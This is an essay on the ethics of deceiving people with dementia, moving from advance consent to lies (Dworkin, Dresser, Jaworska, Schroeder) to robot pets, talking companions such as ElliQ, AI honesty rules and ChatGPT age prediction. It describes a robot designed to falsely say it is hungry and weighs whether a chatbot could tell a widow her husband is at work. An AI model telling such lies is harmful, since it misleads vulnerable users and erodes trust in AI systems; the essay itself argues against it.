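The man may not be able to compare two kinds of iron, but he can say that the tablets make him feel sick and that he misses his walk. His son can ask for a gentler preparation, bring it with breakfast and say, "This is the iron, for getting you up the hill." If his father keeps refusing and the anaemia becomes dangerous, there is a case for the lie about vitamins, but the son should discuss it with the doctor first.

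## A woman who agrees in advance to be lied to: whose permission counts?

Nobody asked the widow, before she became ill, whether a carer could lie to her about her husband. Suppose another woman, Joan, decides this for herself. She is diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease at 70. A month later, while she can still follow the news and argue well about it, she writes, "If I get muddled and the truth would only upset me, my daughter Kate may lie to me."

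Six years later, Joan asks most evenings for her sister Peg, who is dead. Kate says Peg is on holiday, which usually calms Joan. One morning Joan is unusually clear-headed at breakfast. She remembers that the neighbour has had an operation, and she asks where Peg is. When Kate hesitates, Joan tells her not to lie.

If a competent woman said this, she would be withdrawing her permission, and Kate would have to stop. But Joan has forgotten that she ever wrote anything, and by lunchtime she may have forgotten this conversation too.

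Permission to lie is also unusual because Kate can't ask Joan to approve a particular lie without revealing it. Joan had to agree in general and in advance, and she can't check how Kate uses that permission. Still, some people would be glad to give it. Griffin (2018), in *how would you like to be treated if you had dementia*, describes a friend who thought lies might hurt less than the truth. Griffin concludes that people would be wise to discuss their attitude to lying before they get dementia.

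### Dworkin's case for the earlier Joan

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of decisions like Joan's. His main example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had met. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and seemed extremely happy. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. He argued that both her welfare and her autonomy were reasons to follow it.

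The argument about welfare relies on a distinction between experiential and critical interests, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying music or not being bored. Critical interests are interests in having what one values come about, whether or not one experiences it. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought critical interests mattered more, and that Margo still had hers although she had forgotten them. On this view, as *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* summarises it, it would be cruel to put her through a chapter of life that she had not wanted.

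The argument about autonomy depends on why autonomy matters. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argued that it matters because it lets each person shape a life by her own values. He found the popular answer, that people know best what is good for them, unconvincing because we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. In his view, a woman who decides how others should treat her if she gets dementia is shaping part of her life, so they should respect her decision even if she later wants something else. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy.

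Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a paper refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. In one version of the case, the man loses his nerve when he is about to die and asks for blood. Dworkin thought doctors should give it to him, because he is competent and has changed his mind. In another version, the accident that makes him need blood has also deranged him, and he asks for it in that state. Dworkin thought a transfusion would then violate his autonomy. The man will be appalled afterwards in both versions, so the difference depends on whether he was fit to change his mind when he asked, not on his later regret.

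On this view, Joan cannot withdraw her permission during a single lucid morning. Dworkin considered patients who seem to take command of their lives, relapse, and become lucid again much later. He denied that they are autonomous "periodically", because he took autonomy to be the capacity to give structure to a continuing life, and nobody can do that for only a morning. So Kate could tell Joan that Peg is on holiday without violating Joan's autonomy, though Dworkin accepted that there may be other good reasons, such as humanity, to do what a person in Joan's state asks.

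But Dworkin's own conditions leave Kate more room than that. The lucid patients he describes express very different or even contradictory wishes each time they become lucid. Joan's demand, by contrast, is in character if she has hated being fobbed off all her life. Dworkin also required that the patient had actually made a past decision with her present circumstances in mind, and he would not let relatives work out what she would probably have wanted. Joan was thinking of times when she would be muddled, and wrote nothing about a morning when she was clear and asked for the truth.

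Doctors who gave Margo antibiotics would be overriding her decision, but Kate can tell the truth without overriding Joan's, because Joan gave her written permission to lie and did not require her to.

### Dresser's reply

Rebecca Dresser, the legal scholar who wants carers to justify each lie, has argued against views like Dworkin's since the 1980s. Her basic objection is that a decision made today can affect only what happens from today. In her view, it is a pity if Joan's earlier wishes went unmet, but Kate has to do what is best for Joan as she is now. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argued that when people with dementia can still enjoy and take part in their lives, others should sometimes disregard their directives to hasten death.

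Dresser, in *Advance Care Planning*, gives three reasons for limiting such directives: people face barriers to an informed choice, they are bad at predicting life with dementia, and following the directive may harm the person who now has dementia. All three apply to Joan. At 70 she had been told kind lies, but she didn't know what it would be like to hear one every evening for years from people who exchange glances over her head.

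Dresser's approach therefore makes Kate's decision on the clear morning fairly easy. Joan doesn't have to cancel her permission, because it never had much authority over what Kate should do now. Kate should ask whether the truth or a lie would be better for Joan this morning. Joan is calm, curious and able to talk about her sister, which favors the truth. *A Tangled Web* (2021), Dresser's article on everyday deception, accepts that benevolent deception can be justified but finds there are often more respectful and less risky ways to help.

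The approach protects Joan less well as she gets worse. *Remaining True to Ourselves* calls it the "Presentist Model" and quotes Dresser's view that dignity and privacy make no difference to the well-being of many severely impaired patients. If that is right, a lie Joan can't detect does her no harm. Another woman might have written at 70 that nobody must ever lie to her, however confused she became. On the presentist view, her carers could ignore that once she could no longer mind. Many people would feel that the carers had let her down, and Dworkin can explain why.

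Dresser has also raised the possibility that severe dementia replaces one person with another. If so, Joan gave Kate permission to lie to someone else, which Joan had no right to do. But Joan knows her daughter and misses her sister, so it is hard to believe she is someone new. BMJ's *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body* (2019) takes the more ordinary view that dementia typically leaves identity intact. It adds that a person who still has enough decision-making capacity may overrule her earlier directive.

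### Whether Joan still values the truth

Dworkin's theory also fits Joan oddly because her case seems to reverse Margo's, in which the earlier woman had the critical interest and the later one had the pleasures. Joan at 70 mostly wanted to be spared distress, which is an experiential interest, but at 76 she is asking for the truth although it will hurt. If critical interests matter more, the later Joan seems to have the better claim. Dworkin could avoid this conclusion only by denying that her demand for the truth expresses a critical interest.

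Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes this kind of denial. She argues that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to work out how to act on them in a complicated world. In the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease, people often lose the second ability but keep the first. A woman may still be devoted to her family, or convinced that she should help others, but be too confused to act on these values. Jaworska thinks that as long as the woman can value things, her present values have authority over how others treat her, and the people around her should help her live by them.

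The value need not be new. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins discusses a woman who no longer forms new values but still cares deeply about certain things. Joan's wish for honesty may be one of her oldest values.

Jaworska's answer therefore depends on whether "Don't lie to me" expresses a value or a moment's irritation. Hirsch (2023), in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents*, builds on Jaworska's later work to describe how to tell the difference. Caring about something lasts, and the person's feelings change with how well that thing is doing. Three-year-old Paul is delighted when his hamster appears, worries that it is ill when it hides, and before a holiday makes his grandmother swear to check on it daily. His occasional wish for sweets in the morning, by contrast, is gone within an hour. Martha, who has Alzheimer's disease and can't name the month, is content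 after taking part in research and aggressive when staff turn her away.

Kate could look for the same pattern in Joan. If her mother warms to the blunt district nurse, stiffens when a visitor humours her and has said "Don't lie to me" before, she still cares about honesty, and on Jaworska's view that overrides what she wrote at 70. If Joan says it only once and never again shows that she cares about honesty, the case for overriding what she wrote is much weaker. Seana Shiffrin, replying to Dworkin, thinks that being able to control one's experience by one's own choices is itself worth protecting, so on her view Joan's request would count even if no lasting value lay behind it.

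In *Still There*, Carter proposes comparing the values behind an advance directive with those the person expresses now. This is sensible advice for Kate because Joan's past and present values may not conflict. At 70, Joan wanted to avoid pointless misery and trusted her daughter to judge when misery was pointless. If Joan now asks for the truth at breakfast and can take it in, telling her would not cause the pointless misery she wanted to avoid.

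Philosophers have mostly sided with the earlier self. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh calls this the received view and finds it inadequate, and notes that clinicians tend to go by what patients want now. The dispute is most bitter when life is at stake. Cantor considers Lee, whose advance directive appears to rule out treating her pneumonia. Told that a pill can save her, she says "I want to keep living", though she doesn't understand what pneumonia is. Cantor holds that her doctors must follow the directive. Whoever is right, Lee's doctors can't reverse their choice, whereas Kate can tell the truth this morning and decide again tonight.

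Kate should tell Joan the truth: "Peg died, Mum, three years ago. You read the poem at her funeral." If Joan cries, Kate can stay with her.

The evening is harder. Joan is frightened, has forgotten breakfast and is calling for Peg. Her morning demand shouldn't oblige Kate to break the news again every night, since Joan's written permission was meant for these evenings. But it should make Kate more hesitant to use that permission, and if Joan says "Don't lie to me" in the evenings as well, Kate should stop relying on it. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act likewise requires anyone deciding in Joan's best interests to consider both her past and her present wishes, particularly anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, but it doesn't rank them.

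### Why it matters that she named her daughter

Joan gave her permission only to Kate. Schroeder, who thinks wrongful paternalism means acting like someone's parent when one isn't, offers an explanation of why it matters who has permission.

He agrees with Schapiro that paternalism is objectionable when it interferes with autonomy, and that an autonomous choice comes from a person's own self. But parents help to form that self. They will affect who their child becomes, expect to keep doing so for years, and have committed themselves to it, which he calls a committed, forward-looking relationship of influence. So a parent who pushes a child today may be helping her act as the person she is becoming.

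Schroeder gives the example of his seven-year-old daughter, who asked him to help her write a book. He expected her to forget about it, but he took her seriously, offered later bedtimes and put some pressure on her, and within weeks she was the one pressing him. He admits every parent who does this is placing a bet. Earl Woods, who started his son Tiger on golf before he was two, may have won that bet, if Tiger is truly proud of those early years. Schroeder suspects a thousand other golfing fathers have lost it and may have overridden what their children really wanted.

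The account fits Kate less well. She is committed to her mother and influences her every day, but she isn't helping to form a person who will live for another sixty years. Schroeder says that a parent's authority shrinks as the opportunity for future influence shrinks. By that reasoning, Kate's authority over Joan would shrink each year, even as Joan needed more help.

Schroeder mentions a theory that could repair this. The philosopher Hilde Lindemann holds that family and friends partly make people who they are. On that view, Kate can help her mother go on being Joan by remembering what she liked and how she talked. This would give Kate some authority that a stranger lacks, but if Joan always insisted on the truth, it would be authority to be honest with her. *Caring by Lying* also bases its defence of deception on the relationship between carer and patient, and accepts that the argument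 may not hold when dementia is too advanced for them to have one.

Other philosophers start with the target's condition. They hold that Kate may sometimes lie to Joan because of what Joan can no longer do, and then ask separately who has the standing to lie to her. A great advantage of this view is that it explains why Kate may sometimes lie now, when she had no business lying to her mother about a death ten years ago. Kate was just as close and committed then, but Joan's condition has changed.

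Schroeder objects that this view needs an extra rule to tell a daughter from a passer-by. The usual rule is delegation. For example, a swimming coach may bribe a child to finish her lengths because her parents have put him in charge. But grandparents sometimes offer incentives that the parents oppose, and Schroeder doesn't think they always act wrongly, so they seem to have some authority of their own.

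Schroeder acknowledges that closeness also has risks. He allows some paternalism between spouses, siblings and very close friends, and his example is a newly married person who sets out to improve their spouse. He adds that because such influence is sometimes all right, people can honestly misjudge when it is, or deceive themselves in their own favour. Kate may be tempted to deceive herself too. The story about Peg's holiday comforts Joan, but it also saves Kate an hour of tears. If Kate has sold Joan's house and says that the decorators are in, she may be sparing her mother distress or avoiding a row about the money. Joan's permission covers only the first motive, and she is the person least able to find out which one Kate had.

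It seems best to require both that Joan's condition gives someone a reason to lie and that the liar has a relationship or role that makes it her business. In an emergency, one of these may be enough.

### A daughter, a night worker, a teacher, a stranger and a company

The two views agree about more than their defenders suggest, but they reach their answers differently.

| Who wants to lie | If the relationship comes first | If the target's condition comes first |
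|---|---|---|
| Kate, to Joan | She may sometimes, in the parts of life they share | She may when Joan can't cope with the truth |
| A night-shift worker, to Joan | She has little authority of her own and borrows Kate's | Joan's condition gives the same reason at 3 a.m., and the job may give standing |
| A teacher, to a nine-year-old | He has some authority, over schoolwork and for a year or so | The child's immaturity gives a reason, and the school gives him standing |
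| A stranger, to Joan | He has no authority | Joan's condition gives a reason, but he normally lacks standing |
| A company selling a care product | It has no authority, because a sale is not a commitment to Joan | It has no standing unless someone with authority lends it some |

The night worker has the most awkward job. Joan never agreed to be lied to by her, and permission given to one person doesn't usually pass to another. Someone who lends a friend her car hasn't agreed that the friend may lend it on. But if Kate says at six that Peg is on holiday and the worker says at three that Peg is dead, Joan has been lied to and still has to hear that Peg is dead. The worker can often avoid both lying and contradicting Kate by saying, "Kate's coming in the morning, let's ask her." This is true, and it leaves the answer to the person Joan trusted with it.

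A teacher might tell a boy that the head teacher reads every story, to get him to finish his. Schroeder's account allows the teacher some influence here, though it is doubtful whether it allows a falsehood when "I'd like to know how it ends" would work. It doesn't allow the teacher to tell the boy that a friend no longer likes him, even if the friend is a bad influence. A view based only on the boy's immaturity can't distinguish the two cases, because he is just as immature about friends as about stories.

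Schroeder's view has more trouble with strangers. Suppose Joan is stepping into the road to look for Peg, and a stranger falsely calls out that Peg is on the pavement behind her. He has no relationship with Joan, yet hardly anyone would blame him. The view that starts from Joan's condition handles this case better, because her confusion and the traffic give him a reason to lie, and there is no time to fetch someone with better standing. Once she is safe, he no longer has permission to lie, so he should ask whom to ring rather than invent a reason for Peg's absence.

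Suppose the company sells a speaker that detects someone at the front door at night and plays a message. If Kate records "It's the middle of the night, Mum, go back to bed", the company is only relaying her words. If it supplies a stock message such as "Your family is on the way", it has written a lie for thousands of people it knows nothing about. Schroeder notes that organisations can be paternalistic too, and suggests that liberals can object to a paternalistic state because it has no committed relationship with each citizen. The same objection applies to a company, which also profits when relatives renew. Kate is the customer, so a product that makes her evenings quieter may sell well whether or not it is good for Joan.

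### Earlier consent, a role and later thanks

People who lie to someone for her own good appeal to three different grounds, often without separating them.

Joan's earlier consent is the best justification Kate has, because it came from the woman who would bear the consequences, at a time when she could think about them. Its weakness is that Joan wrote only one sentence, without saying which subjects she meant, whether others could lie too, or what Kate should do if Joan later asked for the truth. While the dementia was mild, Kate could have asked her mother every few months whether she still agreed. This would have partly answered Dresser's worry that people choose in ignorance, since Joan would by then have known a little of what dementia was like. Small children can't give this kind of consent because they have never been competent to give it, but a ten-year-old who hates needles can tell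 the nurse not to say when the injection is coming.

A role with duties is a weaker ground, but far more people have it. The night worker can't claim that Joan chose her, but she can say that looking after Joan is her job, that she wrote down what she told Joan and that her manager can ask why. Kate has no manager, so she would do well to tell somebody, perhaps her brother or the district nurse, what she has been saying about Peg and the house. If she is reluctant to mention the house, that may be a sign that something is wrong with what she has been saying about it.

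Parents more often rely on the thought that the child will thank them later. They can at least ask her once she has grown up, though her approval proves little if they shaped the values she judges by. Schroeder's theory has the same difficulty, since parents who bet that the child will come to agree can win by raising her to agree. He concedes that parents can raise children to have distorted values or to be content with a lowly place in society, and that this is wrong for other reasons.

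Few people with dementia will ever be able to give or refuse such thanks. Schroeder ends his article by observing that the fundamental difference between children and adults is that more of a child's life lies ahead of her. Most of Joan's life is behind her, and she is unlikely to recover enough to review what Kate has told her about Peg. Kate may be sure that her mother would have understood, and she may be right, but she is guessing about Joan as she was at 70, not predicting what Joan will come to think.

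The exceptions are people whose confusion is temporary. An infection might make Joan delirious in the first year of her illness, and Kate might get her into the ambulance by saying they are going to see Peg. Once the delirium clears, perhaps within a fortnight, Kate can tell Joan what she did, and Joan can say whether she would want it done again.

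## A robot cat and a talking companion in dementia care

Some Swedish nursing homes keep robot cats and dogs for residents with dementia. The cats purr, meow and stretch when someone strokes them, and the dogs bark and have a simulated heartbeat. Staff had permanently switched off one resident's cat, but she kept a bowl of water and cat food for it in her room and praised it for being so calm and never making a fuss.

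Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues describe her in *Robot Dilemmas*, a study of how care workers deal with residents who take these robots for real animals. The researchers interviewed 93 people who worked at 13 homes and made visits of one to five days to eight homes.

A robot cat is much like a doll that a woman with dementia may take for a baby, except that the cat's meowing keeps encouraging her to treat it as alive. A talking machine can go further because it can answer a widow who asks where her husband is.

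### How staff answer "Is it alive?"

Flora, a care worker, shows a robot cat to a resident, Elisabeth, without explaining what it is. "Is it alive?" Elisabeth asks. Flora does not answer. Elisabeth strokes the cat and asks whether it pees indoors, and Flora says he doesn't. Elisabeth asks the cat whether it wants food, and Flora says he doesn't eat. The cat stretches, and soon Elisabeth is purring back at it.

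Persson, Thunman and colleagues report this encounter in *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, which draws on about 100 hours in five Swedish homes. Apart from calling the cat "he", Flora said nothing false. But Elisabeth had asked a direct question, and within minutes she was treating the cat as real. "It's a toy, but it purrs. Feel" would have answered her question, and she could still have stroked the cat.

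Other residents enjoyed the robots without believing they were real animals. Harry first wondered whether he might hurt the cat by lifting it wrongly, then decided that such cats were "fixed" but "still great". When a robot dog barked at Nora and Stig, they both barked back, and Nora later told a researcher that Stig thought it was real. Some residents who thought the robots were real were unhappy. One woman worried that her meowing cat was hungry or in pain until staff turned off the sound. If people can enjoy a robot cat while knowing what it is, staff have less reason to deceive them about it.

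Only a few of the care workers Redmalm and colleagues met consistently told residents that the animals were robots, as Swedish guidelines require. One who did sometimes had to introduce the same cat several times a day. Another thought it cruel to keep showing residents the battery slot, and compared it to sitting in a cinema beside someone who explains the special effects. The comparison is imperfect, because people in a cinema know they are watching a film.

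Others played along. Three assistant nurses explained together that they weren't tricking anyone, because "it's their reality". The idea also appears outside Sweden. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a similar phrase, *Following Their Realities*, to title their study of how caregivers in a Confucian country see robotic deception.

Playing along can take a lot of planning. When one woman's robot dog needed cleaning, staff secretly swapped it for an identical one, and replaced it twice more when it broke down. Redmalm and colleagues point out that nobody told her an outright lie. But the staff did deceive her, because they wanted her to think she still had the same dog.

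Some staff made the robots seem alive. At one home, they gently tossed the cats into residents' laps so that the cats appeared to have jumped up by themselves. Elsewhere, a care worker would ask residents whether they had fed their cat that day.

A resident stroking a robot cat noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. Then she realised it was a robot and asked why the care worker was tricking her. In Redmalm and colleagues' version, someone had handed her the cat as if it were alive, which makes the story a warning against lying. In Persson and colleagues' version of what seems to be the same story, the care worker had said at the start that the cat was a robot, and later played along with the idea of the vet. If that is right, telling the truth once did not protect the resident from feeling tricked. The same four researchers wrote both papers and heard the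 story second-hand, so it is hard to know which version to believe.

### Which features mislead people

Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met 21 different robots. They sort the features that might mislead people into three groups:

- signs of life, such as breathing, blinking or a heartbeat;
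- apparent intentions, as when a robot dog rolls over to have its belly tickled;
- resemblance to a familiar creature, through fur, childlike gestures or a woman's voice.

Other features, such as hard plastic and clumsy movements, don't reliably break the illusion. Some residents took a robot cat's hard body as a sign that it was injured, and one who saw a robot dog lying still called it "dead, poor old sod".

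The studies cannot show which features mislead people, because each robot combines several and the people around it add to the effect. Only seven of the 26 studies described how the robot was introduced. In one of these, staff treated Hiro, a robot that babbles and cries, as a human baby. When it cried, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. None of the studies reported telling participants the truth afterwards.

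Belief also varied from day to day, and sometimes from one sentence to the next. One resident, looking at a robot cat, said, "The poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" Responses like hers would make it hard to count how many people a robot deceives.

### Deception that nobody intended

Wang and colleagues try to solve this problem by defining deception in terms of what happens in the resident's mind. They borrow a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. A resident hears purring and automatically takes the robot for a cat. If she then reflects, realises that it is a machine and goes on stroking it for fun, she is willingly suspending disbelief, and the robot has not deceived her. But if deliberate thinking never corrects her first impression, she is left with a false belief, which Wang and colleagues count as deception.

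This definition has an advantage over a list of lifelike features because it distinguishes residents who are playing from those who have been fooled. It also explains why a robot that amuses a woman on a good day may deceive her on a bad one.

However, it overrates deliberate thinking, which can make a mistaken belief more secure. Viviane, a resident in Persson and colleagues' study, remarked that her robot cat was very calm and didn't move at all. She had noticed good evidence that it wasn't alive, but had apparently explained it away. A resident who asks a care worker whether the cat is real and gets a false answer may also reason quite carefully to the wrong conclusion.

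The definition also leaves out intention, which is part of the ordinary idea of deception. Someone who mistakes a coat on a door for a burglar has an automatic impression that she fails to correct, but nobody would say the coat deceived her. The woman with the switched-off cat may have made the same kind of mistake, at least at first.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write about the ethics of robots, think we should pay attention to the person deceived as well as the deceiver, because people can form false beliefs that no one intended. This is a good reason to look out for false beliefs, which can distress a resident whether or not anyone intended them. But if we call them all deception, it becomes harder to see who should behave differently.

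It seems clearer to say that a robot misleads a resident when its looks or behaviour give her a false belief, and that a person deceives her when that person wants her to have that belief. The manufacturer may have chosen the fur and purr only to make a pleasant toy, but the care worker who tosses the cat into a resident's lap wants her to think it jumped. If staff discover that a resident thinks her cat is alive, and bring it food to keep her believing this, they are deceiving her from then on, even if nobody caused the belief.

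Wang and colleagues' advice fits this distinction well. They suggest that staff first find out how clear-headed the person is that day, then introduce the robot in a way that hints at what it is, for example by mentioning the sensors in its whiskers. If the person still takes it for an animal, staff may follow her lead but should not encourage the belief. This advice would rule out both the tossed cats and the question about feeding.

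### When the machine can talk

Only six of the 21 robots in the review could speak. One was Ryan, which had an animated woman's face, and its designers had it say that it was feeling hungry. A participant later said they would have liked to take it out to dinner. A robot cat can suggest hunger through its behaviour, but Ryan falsely stated that it was hungry.

In 2023, Cox and colleagues discussed whether robots in dementia care should tell white lies. They reasoned that a robot which fully imitated a human carer would sometimes deceive people, since human carers do. They didn't recommend this, and they raised several difficulties:

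1. A therapeutic lie may work less well the more often someone uses it, so the robot would need the freedom to invent new ones.
2. The robot would have to judge whom it may deceive, and when.
3. If a lie caused harm, it is unclear who would be liable, particularly if a single company controlled the robots.

The first difficulty is now mostly moral. A current chatbot could produce twenty plausible reasons for a husband's absence in a few seconds, but it would find it much harder to determine whether his widow needs any of them.

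Intuition Robotics, which makes the talking companion ElliQ, has published rules about honesty. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. It starts conversations, reminds users about their medicines and offers to ring relatives. The company designed it for older people who live alone, not for people with dementia, though some users will presumably develop dementia while they own one. Washington State's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, began to cover it in 2026.

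*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's ethics code. Two of its authors work for the company, one as chief executive, so the paper is better evidence of what the developers intend than of how the device behaves. In the code, the company promises that ElliQ will never pass itself off as human or try to deceive users about its nature. If a user seems confused about this, ElliQ should remind her that it is a robot. Relatives can suggest goals, such as more exercise, but the user has to agree before ElliQ promotes them.

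### A chatbot asked "Where is my husband?"

Suppose the widow's daughter, Ruth, puts a talking device like this in her mother's kitchen. At three in the morning, the widow comes in and asks it where her husband is.

A good carer who had known the widow for years would know that her husband used to work nights and that she sleeps badly around the anniversary of his death. Ruth could type much of this into the device, but she might not think of the detail that matters.

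The carer would also see whether the widow was curious or already had her coat on. A microphone can pick up sobbing, but not a woman standing silently at the back door. If the device told her that her husband was dead, it could not sit beside her or hold her hand.

The device may also contradict what other people have told her. If the evening carer said that he was at work, a truthful device may undo the carer's effort at three o'clock, and a device that tells its own lie may make things worse by saying he has gone fishing. Human carers contradict each other too, but they can at least talk about it when they change shifts.

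Finally, Ruth can ask the carer for an explanation the next morning, and a manager can retrain or dismiss a carer who lies carelessly. Ruth can complain to the company that sells the device, but nobody there chose what it said to her mother.

The device does have some advantages. It can answer the same question forty times without sounding tired, whereas a carer may sound impatient by the tenth. It can also keep an exact record of the conversation, and hardly any home has records this good of what its human staff say. A carer who read the device's record at seven would learn that the widow had asked nine times between three and four, and that she had stopped when the talk turned to her wedding.

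The ElliQ team discussed whether a relative who pays for the device should have a claim on the user's data, and decided that only the user may permit sharing. This protects a competent user's privacy from her family, but the widow may not understand what she is agreeing to. If nobody else can read the record, nobody can check what the device has been telling her.

The device's patience matters more than the record because it removes the usual excuse for lying. Many care-home staff lie because they are busy, but the device has no other residents to look after, so it can try the slower answers first. It could say, "You're asking about your husband. How did the two of you meet?" and listen to the story as often as she wants to tell it.

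The device could also say, "I don't know where he is," but this is honest only if it has no information about him. Once Ruth has entered the date of his death, the answer is misleading. So as a family gives the device more information to make it a better companion, it has fewer honest ways to avoid the question.

The best answer is probably "That's a question for Ruth. Shall I ring her?" It contains nothing false and brings in someone who knows the widow. Ruth may not welcome a call at three in the morning, and on many nights the question about the wedding will be enough. But if her mother is frightened or about to go out, somebody needs to know, and a device that soothed her with a story might keep anyone from finding out.

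### What the honesty rules allow

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, published a constitution for them in January 2026 that is stricter about lying than most guidance for carers. Anthropic wants Claude basically never to lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, even with white lies that many people think harmless, such as pretending to love a disappointing present. Claude may choose what to emphasise, put hard facts kindly, or openly decline to answer, but it should generally avoid being deliberately vague. Businesses that build products on Claude can limit what it talks about, but they can't exempt it from being honest.

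Anthropic's main reason is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. This reason concerns everyone who uses them, so it would still apply if a particular lie only helped the widow.

Under a narrower rule in the European Union's AI Act, companies must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Such a person might find it obvious that a talking lamp uses AI, but the widow may think somebody is in the kitchen. Under the Act's preamble, companies should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them too.

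People must receive this information no later than their first interaction with the system. That works well for someone who will remember it, but the widow may have forgotten by the next night, so a company that wanted to respect the purpose of the rule would have the device remind her often. The duty probably doesn't cover the Swedish robot cats, because a fixed response to being stroked hardly counts as AI. The rule may therefore not help the residents most likely to mistake a machine for a living thing.

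The three sets of rules treat the device's possible answers quite differently.

| What the device might say | ElliQ's code | Anthropic's constitution | EU disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He's still at work." | Apparently forbidden, since the code promises honest interactions | Forbidden | Not covered |
| "He isn't here tonight." | Unclear | Doubtful, because it is deliberately vague | Not covered |
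| "That's a question for Ruth. Shall I ring her?" | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| "Yes, love, it's me," when she takes the voice for her husband's | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The EU duty requires only that the widow be told she is talking to an AI. A device could comply and still tell her that her dead husband is at work.

Anthropic's rule against vagueness is harder to defend in her case. "He isn't here tonight" is often the kindest thing a human carer can say without lying, and it seems harsh to forbid a machine to say it. But a carer can watch the widow's face and adjust what they say. A device that can't see her may keep giving evasive answers long after she has noticed the evasion, which could frighten her more than a plain refusal.

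### Whether a family or care home may authorise an exception

Ruth might ask the company to let the device tell her mother that her husband is at work. She could argue that the human carers already say this, and that guidelines for therapeutic lying require everyone to tell the same lie. It seems pedantic to forbid a machine to repeat what a carer is allowed to say.

This argument is fairly strong, but it would be stronger if the device's only alternative to lying were to announce that Ruth's father is dead. Ruth can instead tell it not to discuss his death, and to ring her or talk about the wedding if her mother asks where he is. The device would then avoid contradicting the carers without saying anything false.

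Lying to Ruth might be harmless, but the company also has to consider how a setting that allows it would affect other users. If relatives could turn it on by stating that someone has dementia, a son who wanted his competent mother's house could do so too, and the company has no good way to tell his claim from an honest one. Once people knew that the setting existed, any older person with such a device would have less reason to trust it, because her children might have turned the setting on.

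A care home is in some ways better placed than a family, because it can follow the guidelines for therapeutic lying and have someone review the agreed answer each month. But it is also a business with too few staff at night, and a device that keeps residents quiet saves it money. If any exception were acceptable, a named person should have to approve the specific sentence for each resident and read the record of how she responded. A general permission to say whatever calms people would let a machine make up lies without anyone judging whether the resident needed them.

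Joan's case is different because she agreed in advance that her daughter Kate might lie to her. Suppose she had also written that the speaker in her kitchen might do so. Anthropic doesn't count role-play as lying when the user has set it up, so Joan at 70 could ask a chatbot to pretend that her dead sister Peg was on holiday. But it is a pretence only while Joan knows about it. By 76 she has forgotten her request, so the chatbot would be lying if it told her the same thing.

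Joan's permission would still count for something, and for more than Ruth's request. Very few people have had the chance to give or refuse such permission. *Designing user centered policy for social robotics* (2026) examines 47 international policies and draws on interviews with 17 experts on ageing and dementia, some with personal experience. It finds that the people who use social robots have had little say in policies about the robots. Companies could start by asking new customers, while they can still answer, what they would want a device to say if they became confused.

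For now, the best policy is to let families and care homes decide which subjects a device avoids and whom it calls, but not to let them authorise false answers. The hardest case for this policy is a winter night when the widow is at the front door in her nightdress, leaving to meet her husband from work. A passing stranger could be excused for telling her that he was already on his way home. The device should first say, "It's freezing out there. Sit down a minute, I'm ringing Ruth," and sound an alarm if Ruth doesn't answer. If the widow goes out anyway, someone needs to fetch her, and she probably wouldn't hear a lie told by a device in the kitchen.

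## ChatGPT guesses that a user is under 18

OpenAI often has only a user's word for their age, and a thirteen-year-old can type in any date of birth. In January 2026, the company began to guess which ChatGPT users are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its software considers how long an account has existed, what times of day the user is active, how they use the account over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about. When the software has too little information, OpenAI treats the user as under 18.

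Suppose Maya is 34, works nights and is teaching herself school algebra. She has used the adult version for months, but age predictions can change, and a new one puts her under 18. Her account stays open, but ChatGPT switches it to the teen version. She gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. To verify it, she sends an outside company called Persona a live selfie or a photo of an official ID, depending on her country. Persona deletes the picture within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimate of her age. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops making predictions about her. If she would rather not send a picture, she can stay in the teen version.

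The software can also mistakenly reclassify a fifteen-year-old as an adult. He then loses the teen protections and his parents lose any controls they had over his account, though OpenAI notifies both the teenager and his parents.

### What the teen version changes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested it and describes it in *ChatGPT for Teens* as a set of filters, instructions and features that OpenAI switches on for these accounts, rather than a separate app or model.

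The rules behind it come from the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) gives four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals;
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help;
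- treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults;
- be transparent by setting clear expectations.

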